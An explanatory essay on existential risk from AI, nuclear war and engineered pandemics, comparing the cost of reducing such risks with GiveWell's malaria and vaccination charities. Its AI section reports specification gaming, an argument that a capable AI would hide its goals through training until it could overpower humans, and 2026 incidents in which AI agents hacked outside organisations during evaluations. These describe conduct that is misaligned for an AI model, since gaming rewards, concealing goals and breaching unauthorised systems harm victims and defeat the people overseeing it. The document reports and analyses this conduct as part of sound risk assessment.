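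The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capabilities index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of about 126, and Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Since September 2024 the best score has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year. The index doesn't depend on one set of tasks, so it supports METR's finding that progress has been rapid. But no score marks the point at which a system can do nearly all the work people do, so the index can't provide a date either.

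Forecasters have to fill that gap with judgement, and their forecasts cover a wide range of dates. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gave 2030 as his median year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. He considered 2028 the single most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of that year, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Forecasts on the site had shortened from about 50 years away to about five in only five years, so they could change again, in either direction.

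There may also be a delay between very intelligent AI and AI that could threaten anyone. Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would still need years of experience before running a large company. He estimates the delay at between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

Most of these forecasts, including the later ones from the expert panels, still put AGI within the lifetimes of most people alive today. Someone could accept all of them and reject the view that catastrophe is near by disputing what AGI would do.

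### Whether AGI would cause a catastrophe

The theoretical case begins with how developers train AI. They reward a system for scoring well on some measure, which rarely captures exactly what they want. Shulman and Thornley collect examples. One program paused a game of Tetris forever so that it could not lose. A robot hand used the camera's angle to convince human judges that it was completing its task. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. Researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and when they moved the coin, the model kept running to the right.

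Such failures did little harm because people could switch the system off or retrain it. Shulman and Thornley expect this to change as systems become more capable. A powerful AGI with almost any goal could learn that it is less likely to achieve that goal if someone turns it off or alters it. It would then have reason to perform well in training and hide its real goal until AI systems were collectively strong enough to defeat any human response. Competition adds to the danger because the companies and countries that most underestimate the risk are the most likely to deploy a system first. In a 2025 index that Grey and Segerie reproduce, none of the seven AI companies assessed scored above a D for its preparations against existential risks.

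The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this argument moves too quickly from the usefulness of power to a takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- power would help an agent to achieve many different goals;
- many intelligent agents will pursue power;
- many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

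The argument depends on the last claim, but its supporters mostly defend the one about usefulness. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A misaligned AI system isn't necessarily dangerous, either. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but to be dangerous it would have to care extremely little about what happens to people, or so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns the value of keeping options open, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't establish the catastrophic claim.

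Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will misread instructions as crudely as the video-game programs did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, by then an old model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The reply to Thorstad is that a model can identify the right answer without acting on it. Like Thorstad, Ord had noticed that language models train on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, whereas the game-playing systems of the 2010s had no information about human values. He concluded that the remaining problem was "making them care". Thorstad's test shows what a model writes when asked about an obviously monstrous plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model will do several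 hours into a difficult task, when nobody is asking it about right and wrong.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence on that point. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Nobody had authorised the agents to attack these targets. METR investigated the OpenAI case in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

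These incidents resemble the Tetris program's behaviour, but they had victims outside the laboratory. They show that systems that can explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong will sometimes do it, and that leading companies can fail to contain them. That makes Thorstad's optimism about moral understanding harder to maintain. They don't show that any agent wanted lasting power over people. The agents were already working on hacking tasks, and people later discovered the attacks and responded. In terms of Carlsmith's table, the incidents make it easier to believe that misaligned systems will act against people's wishes. They leave open how often a failure would grow beyond anyone's ability to correct it, which is where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

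More incidents may not settle that. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of deaths AI has caused so far, as researchers have done with terrorist attacks. There have been too few deaths to show a trend, and the projection would probably give a tiny risk of extinction. But that estimate would apply to present systems, and the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe given AGI, whether 1% or 20%, summarizes how persuasive someone finds the arguments.

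### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

For nuclear war there is a record of about eighty years to consult, though it is hard to interpret. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but the Cuban Missile Crisis and a series of declassified accidents and false alarms suggest that luck had something to do with it. Shulman and Thornley report these estimates:

| Source | Event | Probability |
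|---|---|---|
| Luisa Rodriguez, combining experts and superforecasters | Nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.38% a year |
| Martin Hellman | The same, starting from a crisis like the Cuban one | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |
| Metaculus | Thermonuclear war between any countries | 11% before 2070 |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 5% in a century |
| Shulman and Thornley | Full-scale nuclear war | About 3% in a century |

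A risk of 0.38% a year comes to about 11% over thirty years and 32% over a century. The century figure is six times Ord's, partly because Rodriguez's number includes wars that stop well short of full scale. Most of these estimates are a few years old, and Ord thought in 2024 that the danger had grown. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear risk, had stopped funding it.

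How many people such a war would kill depends on how severe a nuclear winter it would cause, which is disputed. One group of climate modellers expects the smoke to destroy most crops. Others doubt that the effects would be nearly so severe. The severity depends heavily on how much soot would rise above the height at which rain washes it out. Rodriguez partly accepted the pessimistic modelling and estimated that a war between the US and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of severe cooling and better emergency food supplies, but still puts expected deaths in the billions.

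Neither position implies that extinction is likely. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, fifty times lower than his estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, because he knows of no scientific account of how existing arsenals could kill everyone. So there is stronger evidence that a nuclear catastrophe could happen within decades than that an AI catastrophe could, but weaker evidence that it would be existential.

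The case for worrying about engineered pandemics also rests on past events. Laboratories have repeatedly leaked dangerous pathogens, several countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents but lacked the expertise. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. If it did, one laboratory's mistake may have killed more than 25 million people.

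Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it did. This implies a 7.6% chance of such a fall caused by an engineered pathogen. Attendees at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill a billion people this century, and 2% for the chance that one would kill everyone.

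Defences have improved too. New vaccines usually took many years to develop before Covid-19, when several teams produced one within a year. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing the genetic material in waste water to detect new diseases early, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, because both would work against previously unknown pathogens. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI systems that help people learn biology may increase the number of people who could start one.

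Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17% chance that an event kills at least five billion people within a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% a decade, or 5% over thirty years. They count all of Ord's 10% as risk of mass death, but it includes futures in which AI disempowers people without killing them, which would make 5% too high. They also assume that the risk is spread evenly. That is unlikely if AGI arrives in the 2030s, which would make 5% too low for the next thirty years.

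### Are the published estimates inflated?

Thorstad's criticism goes beyond the argument about power. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he calls the estimates that support work on existential risk "pessimistically high". In an interview with the bioethics podcasters Pierson and Gibert (*David Thorstad*), he said that he doesn't think the risk is very high and that effective altruists had moved from well-supported work on global health to something with much less evidence behind it. He said that he admires the movement's insistence on evidence in choosing charities, but he complains that its members stopped insisting on it when they turned to the distant future.

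There is also a statistical reason to expect inflated estimates. When someone ranks many options using rough estimates, the top option's estimate is likely to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and an analyst's guesses are sometimes a hundred times too high and sometimes a hundred times too low, the threat at the top of the analyst's list will probably appear to have a 1% chance. The analyst will then recommend working on it.

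titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, built a simulation of this process. With his preferred settings, the ranking overestimated the top threat by a median factor of more than 50,000. Dividing Ord's 10% by that gives one in 500,000. But the result depends heavily on how large the errors are and how the true risks vary. When he tried milder assumptions in answer to a critic, the median overestimate was a little over a hundred, which would leave Ord's figure at about 0.1%. He describes the whole exercise as unrigorous and himself as no expert.

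The effect is real, and anyone who worries about AI because it came top of a list should lower their estimate somewhat. The simulation doesn't settle how much, because it treats each estimate as a true value plus random error and uses no information except the number itself. People who have examined the reasons for an estimate have more information than that. If their reasons are bad, as Thorstad thinks, he can show it by criticising them directly, and the curse adds little. A general expectation of error shouldn't outweigh good reasons by a factor of 50,000.

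Failed predictions are another reason for suspicion. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned in 1960 that nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years if the arms race continued. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Intelligent people believed both predictions, and both were wrong. More recently, in Ord's own subject, many of the direst forecasts about climate change assumed a path of very high emissions, and by 2024 it was clear that the world was not on it.

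A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people acted on the warning or because the danger was overestimated, and only the second shows that the forecaster was too gloomy. Ord's account of why the climate risk fell includes both. Emissions came in lower partly because people acted on the warnings, and scientists found that the climate was less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide than they had feared. Any record of past extinction predictions will show only failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. Predictions of lesser disasters don't have this problem, so the failed ones by Snow and Ehrlich count against confident, dated forecasts of doom. They count much less against someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and so expects it not to happen.

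Reassuring predictions have failed too. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that war between great powers this decade seemed "almost unthinkable". Two years later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and he now thinks the invasion brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war.

### Sceptics about AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, disputes the forecast dates, arguing in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made similar criticisms, and he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Rising scores from METR and Epoch don't refute these criticisms, because a system could keep improving on measurable tasks and still lack something essential. Ord takes this possibility seriously,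 and says the field may need new ideas if scaling up present methods hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s.

But this is an argument for later dates. Carlsmith's chain doesn't require AGI to be a language model, and AGI built by some other method may not learn from human moral writing, which is a reassuring feature of language models. If LeCun and Marcus are right about the technology, the chance of catastrophe by 2040 would fall a good deal, but the chance by 2100 might hardly change.

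The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that waiting for firm evidence of an existential risk may mean acting too late. But governments have to set priorities, and they spend little on preparing for an alien invasion. A 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority, so it matters whether anyone can justify that estimate. Insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory to calculate from.

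Shulman and Thornley answer that the estimates needn't be accurate to be useful, so long as the true risk is above some low threshold. This argument is strong for nuclear war, where they think it would be reckless to assume a risk below 1% this century and can cite the close calls. It is weaker for AI, because people dispute whether the risk is above the threshold. Carlsmith's figure and the superforecasters' figure are both above one in a thousand, but titotal's harshest correction would put the risk far below that. A government or donor that ignores the estimates still has to act on some view of the risk, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or nobody can reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies as much to a confident claim that the risk is one in a million as to a confident claim that it is 10%.

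## The cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk

A donor who counts only people alive today can compare work on existential risk with malaria prevention by asking what it costs to prevent one death. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the calculation is:

cost per expected life saved = money spent ÷ (people alive × absolute reduction in the chance that the catastrophe kills them)

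Calculating the cost per life saved requires the absolute reduction in risk, measured in percentage points. A programme that cuts a risk from 10% to 9.9% reduces it by 1% in relative terms, but people also describe a cut from 10% to 9% as a 1% reduction. Confusing the two here makes the cost per life wrong by a factor of ten.

The number of lives saved is an average over very different possible outcomes. A safety programme will probably save no one but has a tiny chance of saving everyone, while a malaria charity that treats enough children will almost certainly save some of them. A donor who dislikes long odds therefore has a reason to prefer the charity, even when the two cost the same per expected life saved.

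In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander used this kind of calculation to look for a case where counting future people would change someone's decision. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 7,000 present lives in expectation. Saving 7,000 people through the charities GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million. If spending $30 million on existential risk cut the risk by less than one in a million, a donor who cared only about present people should choose the charities, while a longtermist might not. Alexander doubted that this would come up in practice. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small, and that $30 million could probably cut the risk by much more than one in a million.

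In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland questioned both points. At the rate in Alexander's example, $3 billion would buy a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. Another researcher had recently proposed a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for a reduction of that size, so the cost in Alexander's example was only three times the fund's maximum. With estimates this rough, a factor of three is well within the likely error. Lifland also pointed out that people act on tiny probabilities all the time. One day's work by an average AI safety researcher must change the risk by far less than one in a million, and organisations still pay for it.

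### What GiveWell's charities cost

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates the average cost of saving a life through the grants GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. The $4,500 Lifland used for nets in 2022 is now slightly low, but it is still fair for the four programs as a group.

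GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) explains a lower estimate of $3,000 per life saved, for malaria medicine in Nigeria. Each monthly treatment costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 treatments, so $3,000 pays for about 500 children. GiveWell estimates how many of those children the medicine saves from malaria, using local death rates, the 70% of malaria deaths that happen in the treatment season, and a 46% reduction in deaths among children who take the medicine. It also adjusts for how donations affect what other funders do.

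These estimates are uncertain, but researchers can compare deaths among treated and untreated children, while they have no similar way to measure whether a safety programme prevented extinction.

The charities also set an unusually high standard. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, notes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that government health services in Britain and the United States will spend over $1 million to save a life. A programme that saves lives for $100,000 each would be cheap compared with that, but would still do much less good per dollar than malaria medicine.

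### Lifland's table

Lifland was suspicious of the claim that people should work on existential risk whether or not they care about future generations. To test it, he estimated the cost of saving a present life in several ways:

| Cause | Money | Risk this century | Share of risk removed | Deaths if it happens | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion | 10% | 1% | 8 billion | $375 |
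| Pandemics, unadjusted | $250 billion | 3% | 1% | 8 billion | $104,167 |
| Pandemics, his best guess | | | | | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion | 40% | 1% | 5 billion | $1,250 |
| Bed nets | | | | | $4,500 |

The risk estimates for AI and pandemics are Toby Ord's. For AI, eliminating 1% of a 10% risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 8 million lives out of 8 billion. At a cost of $3 billion, that is $375 per life.

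The $3 billion comes from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland had to guess how long the spending would last and whether the 1% was absolute or relative, and he chose 30 years and relative. In a version of the profile, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put the field's spending at only $10 million a year and judged that doubling the effort would remove around 1% of the risk. If that takes an extra $10 million a year, Lifland's method gives $37.50 a life. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the estimate was much too optimistic given the projects available to fund.

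The pandemic figure is based on *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which uses a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century of this protection at about $250 billion. For pandemics that threaten extinction, they assumed it would remove only 1% of the risk, because anyone who designed such a disease would probably make it able to defeat medical defences. With Ord's 3% estimate of the risk, saving a life costs $104,167, more than 20 times as much as saving one with bed nets.

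Lifland then lowered the estimated cost per life about a hundredfold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had described their assumptions as conservative, so he thought the true cost might be ten or a hundred times lower. He chose the optimistic end because work against the worst pandemics should also prevent smaller ones. Both reasons have some merit. Improving clinics everywhere is an expensive way to stop an engineered pathogen, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie give examples of cheaper work. The three-person unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, cost less than $1 million a year, compared with about $77 million for the equivalent body for chemical weapons. Money spent on developing vaccines quickly would also help in ordinary epidemics. But neither reason supports a factor of a hundred in particular, and with a factor of ten, pandemic work would cost about $10,000 per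 life saved, which is more than bed nets cost.

For nuclear war, Lifland knew of no estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk, so he assumed the same tractability as for pandemics. But he wrote $25 billion where the source figure was $250 billion. He may have meant to include a tenfold optimistic adjustment, though he didn't mention one. With $250 billion, the cost is $12,500 a life, or $125 with the hundredfold adjustment he used for pandemics. At $125, reducing the risk of nuclear war would save lives for less money than reducing the risk from AI.

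He also combined a 40% chance of any nuclear war with the average death toll of a full-scale one. Ord estimates the chance of full-scale war at 5%, which would raise the cost of saving a life eightfold, to $10,000 even with the lower spending figure.

Lifland's table also estimated that existential risk work in general saves a life for $125 to $1,250. He divided the proposed fund's price range for reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points by 800,000 lives, which is 0.01% of 8 billion people. One commenter objected that the price range was only what the fund's proposer was willing to pay, and that announcing that GiveWell should fund charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't create any such charities. The proposer replied that it wouldn't be very surprising if existential risk work saved present lives more cheaply than global health did. He said global health funders had begun with programmes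 backed by a lot of evidence, whereas people working on existential risk had been willing to back uncertain and strange-sounding ideas. But he said that many of his numbers came from an afternoon's thinking, and that some of his favourite projects, such as refuges, would help humanity recover but would not save most of the people alive at the time.

Of Lifland's estimates, only the one for AI beats bed nets without a generous adjustment or a doubtful input, and it depends on a judgement about tractability that nobody has tested. Lifland himself thought the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He treated existential risk and global health as roughly tied, and concluded that a strong preference for existential risk may require caring about future people. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, similarly said that a cause only 4 to 20 times better on such numbers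 was not a "slam dunk".

Lifland also included animal welfare, at $450 for the equivalent of one human life. That figure depends almost entirely on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and some of his readers thought the true cost was far lower. A donor who gives animals substantial weight may therefore prefer animal welfare work to work on either malaria or AI.

### Lewis's estimate and the replies

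Four years earlier, Gregory Lewis had reached a much less favourable result in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He measured the cost of an extra year of life, which takes into account the ages of the people saved. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by 1% of its value. A year's spending would cut that year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%, a reduction of one in a million. This would save about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 each.

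Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers, and his model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. It also gave an average of about 330,000 years saved per billion dollars, or about $3,000 per year. The mean cost is higher because averaging costs gives a lot of weight to cases where the money achieves little. The $3,000 figure is the right one for someone who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation.

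Malaria prevention costs less than either figure. If a child saved for $4,500 lives another 60 years, each year of life costs $75. Lewis agreed that reducing existential risk was unlikely to be the best use of money for someone who gives no weight to future people, though he thought it was better value than extra healthcare in rich countries.

One reader had already made a much lower estimate for AI. He assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years and that another $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of that risk, which gives $125 per life saved. Lewis's basic assumptions imply about $130,000 per life, roughly a thousand times more. Both counted only people already alive and assumed that the spending would remove 1% of the risk. Nearly all of the gap arises because the reader assumed a risk ten times higher and spending of $1 billion once, whereas Lewis assumed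 $1 billion every year for a century.

Another reader first thought that Lewis meant a single payment, and calculated a cost of only $40 per year of life. Lewis confirmed that one payment with an effect lasting all century would be a hundred times better value. The right assumption depends on the work. A laboratory that monitors for new diseases needs money every year, while a method for controlling AI systems could remain useful long after someone has paid for the research, though it might become obsolete when developers change how they build AI.

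A model built at the Centre for Effective Altruism was even more favourable. It put the cost at £2 for each year of healthy life, assuming that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by one percentage point. One of its builders told Lewis that the £2 should have been at least 10 to 100 times higher, and that the estimate of what researchers could achieve was based only on what sounded reasonable.

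### Present people grow old and die

Lifland's calculation assumes that a catastrophe at any time this century would kill 8 billion people who count. One of his readers pointed out that this makes his estimates too favourable to work on existential risk, because many of the victims of a late catastrophe haven't been born yet.

A simple example shows roughly how large the correction is. Suppose that the same number of today's people die each year, until none are left after 80 years. If the danger is the same in each of the next 100 years, an average of 40% of today's people will be alive when the catastrophe comes, and Lifland's $375 for AI rises to about $940. The survivors will also have fewer years left to live, so the cost per year of life rises more, to nearly four times the original. But if almost all the danger comes about ten years from now, around 88% of today's people will still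 be alive, and the cost per life rises only to about $430.

Someone who expects catastrophe soon therefore has little reason to adjust Lifland's figure for ageing, but someone who expects it late in the century has much more reason to. The adjustment to Lewis's estimate depends on when the money is spent, because he compared each year's spending with that year's risk. One of his readers calculated that waiting ten years would raise the cost of a year of life from about $9,000 to $12,000. Malaria charities mostly avoid this problem because they tend to spend donations within a year or two, when nearly all the children they help have already been born.

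Some philosophers who reject the value of creating extra people would still count future people who will exist whatever we do. As Lewis noted, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer seems wrong even though its victims have not yet been born. On this view, it matters less that new people will replace those alive today. However, a large project changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations there may be hardly anyone who would have existed both with and without it.

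Donors can also disagree about how bad it is to die at different ages. Some philosophers think that death is worse for a 20-year-old than for a two-year-old, who has hardly any connection yet with the adult they would become. This view lowers the value of malaria charities, which mainly save children under five. But it also lowers the value of everyone's distant years, because people change as they age, so it counts to some extent against preventing extinction.

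### How much $1 billion has to achieve

To match the charities, $1 billion spent on existential risk would have to lower the absolute chance of everyone dying by about 0.003 percentage points. At $4,500 a life, the charities would save about 222,000 people with that money, or 0.0027% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The required reduction is 0.0022 points if the standard is GiveWell's most expensive charity and 0.0035 points if it is the cheapest.

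The proportion of the risk that the money has to remove depends on how large the risk is:

| Chance that a catastrophe kills everyone now alive | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 in 500,000 | More than all of it |

The Summit attendees' median was 25%, but that included permanent disempowerment. If only half of the risk is a risk of death, as Greenblatt's guess about AI takeovers suggests, the required share doubles to 0.02%. The last row is Ord's estimate for AI after titotal's harshest correction. At that level, removing the entire risk would save about 16,000 people in expectation, the same number that malaria charities could save for $74 million.

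Many members of the public think the risk is even lower. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* mentions a survey in which over 30% of people guessed that the chance of extinction was under 1 in 10 million. If they are right, eliminating the risk would be worth less than $4 million by GiveWell's standard.

Among people who take the risk seriously, though, how much of it money can remove usually matters more than its exact probability. Lifland's AI estimate assumes that $1 billion removes about 0.33% of the risk. At that rate, AI safety saves a life for less than malaria prevention does if the risk is above 0.8%. A typical AI researcher's 5% or 10% is above that threshold even if only a quarter of it is a risk of death, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. If $1 billion removes only 0.004% of the risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for pandemics, the risk would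 have to be above 68%, and hardly anyone in the surveys would choose existential risk on that basis.

These two assumptions about tractability differ by a factor of more than 80, while moving from a 5% risk to a 25% risk changes the result by a factor of five. Someone's estimate of the risk is most likely to determine their choice of cause when their view of tractability lies between these two assumptions. For example, if $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk, the break-even point is 2.7%, which is well above the superforecasters' estimate and well below the Summit median.

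Supporters of AI safety sometimes argue that even a plan with poor odds would be worth paying for. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed a 6% risk and a project that could remove a tenth of it. He put the chance of finding such a project at 10%, and the chance of then carrying it out successfully at 10%. For a population of 8 billion, the plan would save 480,000 lives in expectation. At the $4,000 he assumed it costs to save a life with bed nets, it would be worth up to $1.9 billion. But this result depends on such a project existing at that price, and the argument includes no independent reason to believe that one does.

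### Diminishing returns

A donation today will probably do less good than the average for all safety work, because it adds to what others are already spending and the best opportunities may be gone. Todd made this point in reply to Lifland. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades. Extra donations might then do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion.

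In an earlier newsletter, Todd had calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost under $234 billion. (At $4,500 per life and with today's population, the limit is about $370 billion.) He thought the first percentage point might cost $10 billion, making it more than 20 times as cost-effective as the charities, while the next might cost over $100 billion and be at best about twice as cost-effective. He concluded that reducing existential risk could be a contender for the top cause even if only present lives count, but that an extra donation to GiveWell's charities might well save lives more cheaply.

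One common way to model diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of a field's spending removes the same share of the risk. With Wiblin's figure of 1% per doubling, a 10% risk and 30 years of spending, saving an extra life costs $37.50 when the field spends $10 million a year, $375 when it spends $100 million and $4,500 when it spends $1.2 billion. Above that level, malaria prevention saves a life for less money. For someone who thinks the risk is 25%, the threshold is $3 billion a year.

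The same rule gives much higher costs for pandemics because that field is larger. Todd estimates that philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention is $1 billion a year, and that total spending aimed at the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. With Ord's 3% risk, doubling the philanthropic spending costs $12,500 per life saved if other spending doesn't affect the result. Doubling total spending, taken as $10 billion, costs $125,000 per life, close to Lifland's unadjusted starting figure. Particular projects may do far better, and a donor who knows of one should judge it directly.

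Returns don't necessarily fall from the start. Lifland replied that AI safety was still so young that researchers hadn't agreed on basic methods, so there might be no easy gains to use up. Another commenter expected returns to diminish throughout, but thought they might rise a little over the first $100 million. Lifland also thought it unclear whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. A project that might speed up the development of dangerous AI could leave the risk unchanged or increase it, in which case concern about extinction, however great, wouldn't justify funding it.

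Elliott Thornley, who wrote a cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes with Carl Shulman, later said that the more optimistic of their calculations came to about $9,000 for each life saved among people alive today. This is far below the roughly $10 million that the American government will spend to prevent a death, but $9,000 spent on malaria prevention could save about two people.

A critic thought this was clearly wrong. He argued that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost $26 billion in today's money, would save present lives for $325 each if it lowered existential risk by 1%. That figure is correct if he meant one percentage point. If he meant 1% of a 10% risk, the cost is $3,250 per life, and the advantage over malaria prevention nearly disappears. Thornley replied that there was little evidence about how much any project would reduce the risk, so all such calculations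 had to rely partly on intuition.

The AI safety researchers whom Clarke and his colleagues surveyed in 2020 were much more hopeful about their own work. On average, they thought their movement's future efforts would lower the risk by nine percentage points. If that whole reduction were in the chance of everyone dying, it would save an expected 740 million people alive today, and the movement could spend $3.3 trillion before its average cost per life reached $4,500. The last dollar spent could achieve far less than the average dollar.

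Working time can be scarcer than money. If 10,000 researchers could lower the risk by one percentage point in ten years, as the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed in its model, each would save about 820 people alive today per year of work, in expectation. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, a researcher would save about eight people a year, as many as a yearly donation of $37,000 to GiveWell's charities would. Few people can donate that much, so a person with the right skills could reasonably choose a career in AI safety and still donate to malaria prevention.

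## Government cost-benefit tests

American agencies will spend about $10 million to prevent one death, roughly 2,000 times what a donor needs to save a child from malaria. Work on existential risk can therefore be an excellent use of taxes even if it is a poor use of donations. The gap between the two standards is less than 2,000-fold for this work, because a donor can count everyone alive, while a government mostly counts its own citizens, and only about one person in 24 lives in the United States. At $10 million a life, $1 billion of public money has to save 100 Americans in expectation, which it would do by lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.00003 percentage points. A donor's $1 billion has to lower that chance by 0.0027 points to match malaria prevention, about 90 times as much.

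### How agencies value a life

Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, and derive it from what people will pay to make their own lives slightly safer. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies estimate the value mainly by comparing wages in dangerous jobs with wages in safer ones. The US Department of Transportation has raised its figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 as prices and incomes have grown, so $10 million is now on the low side.

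The government doesn't always apply this test. According to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the health harms of fine particles and ozone. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the method more than forty years ago, told Newsday that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented".

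### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply the usual method to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They start from the 17% risk for the century, or 1.85% a decade, that they get by combining Ord's estimates, and work out what it means for one person:

an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade = 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%

The calculation uses 5/9 because a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion. About 6% of Americans will die of other causes during the decade, which lowers the result only slightly. Road accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or 0.12% of the population over a decade, so on these figures the average American is at least eight times as likely to die in a catastrophe as in a road accident.

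They then add up the cost of a package of measures that the US government could fund for ten years:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's 2023 biodefence plan, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would test waterways and waste water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
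| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | About $320 billion |

To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley put this cost at $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend that number, they imagine a huge set of possible worlds, in which each possibility we are uncertain about appears as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds.

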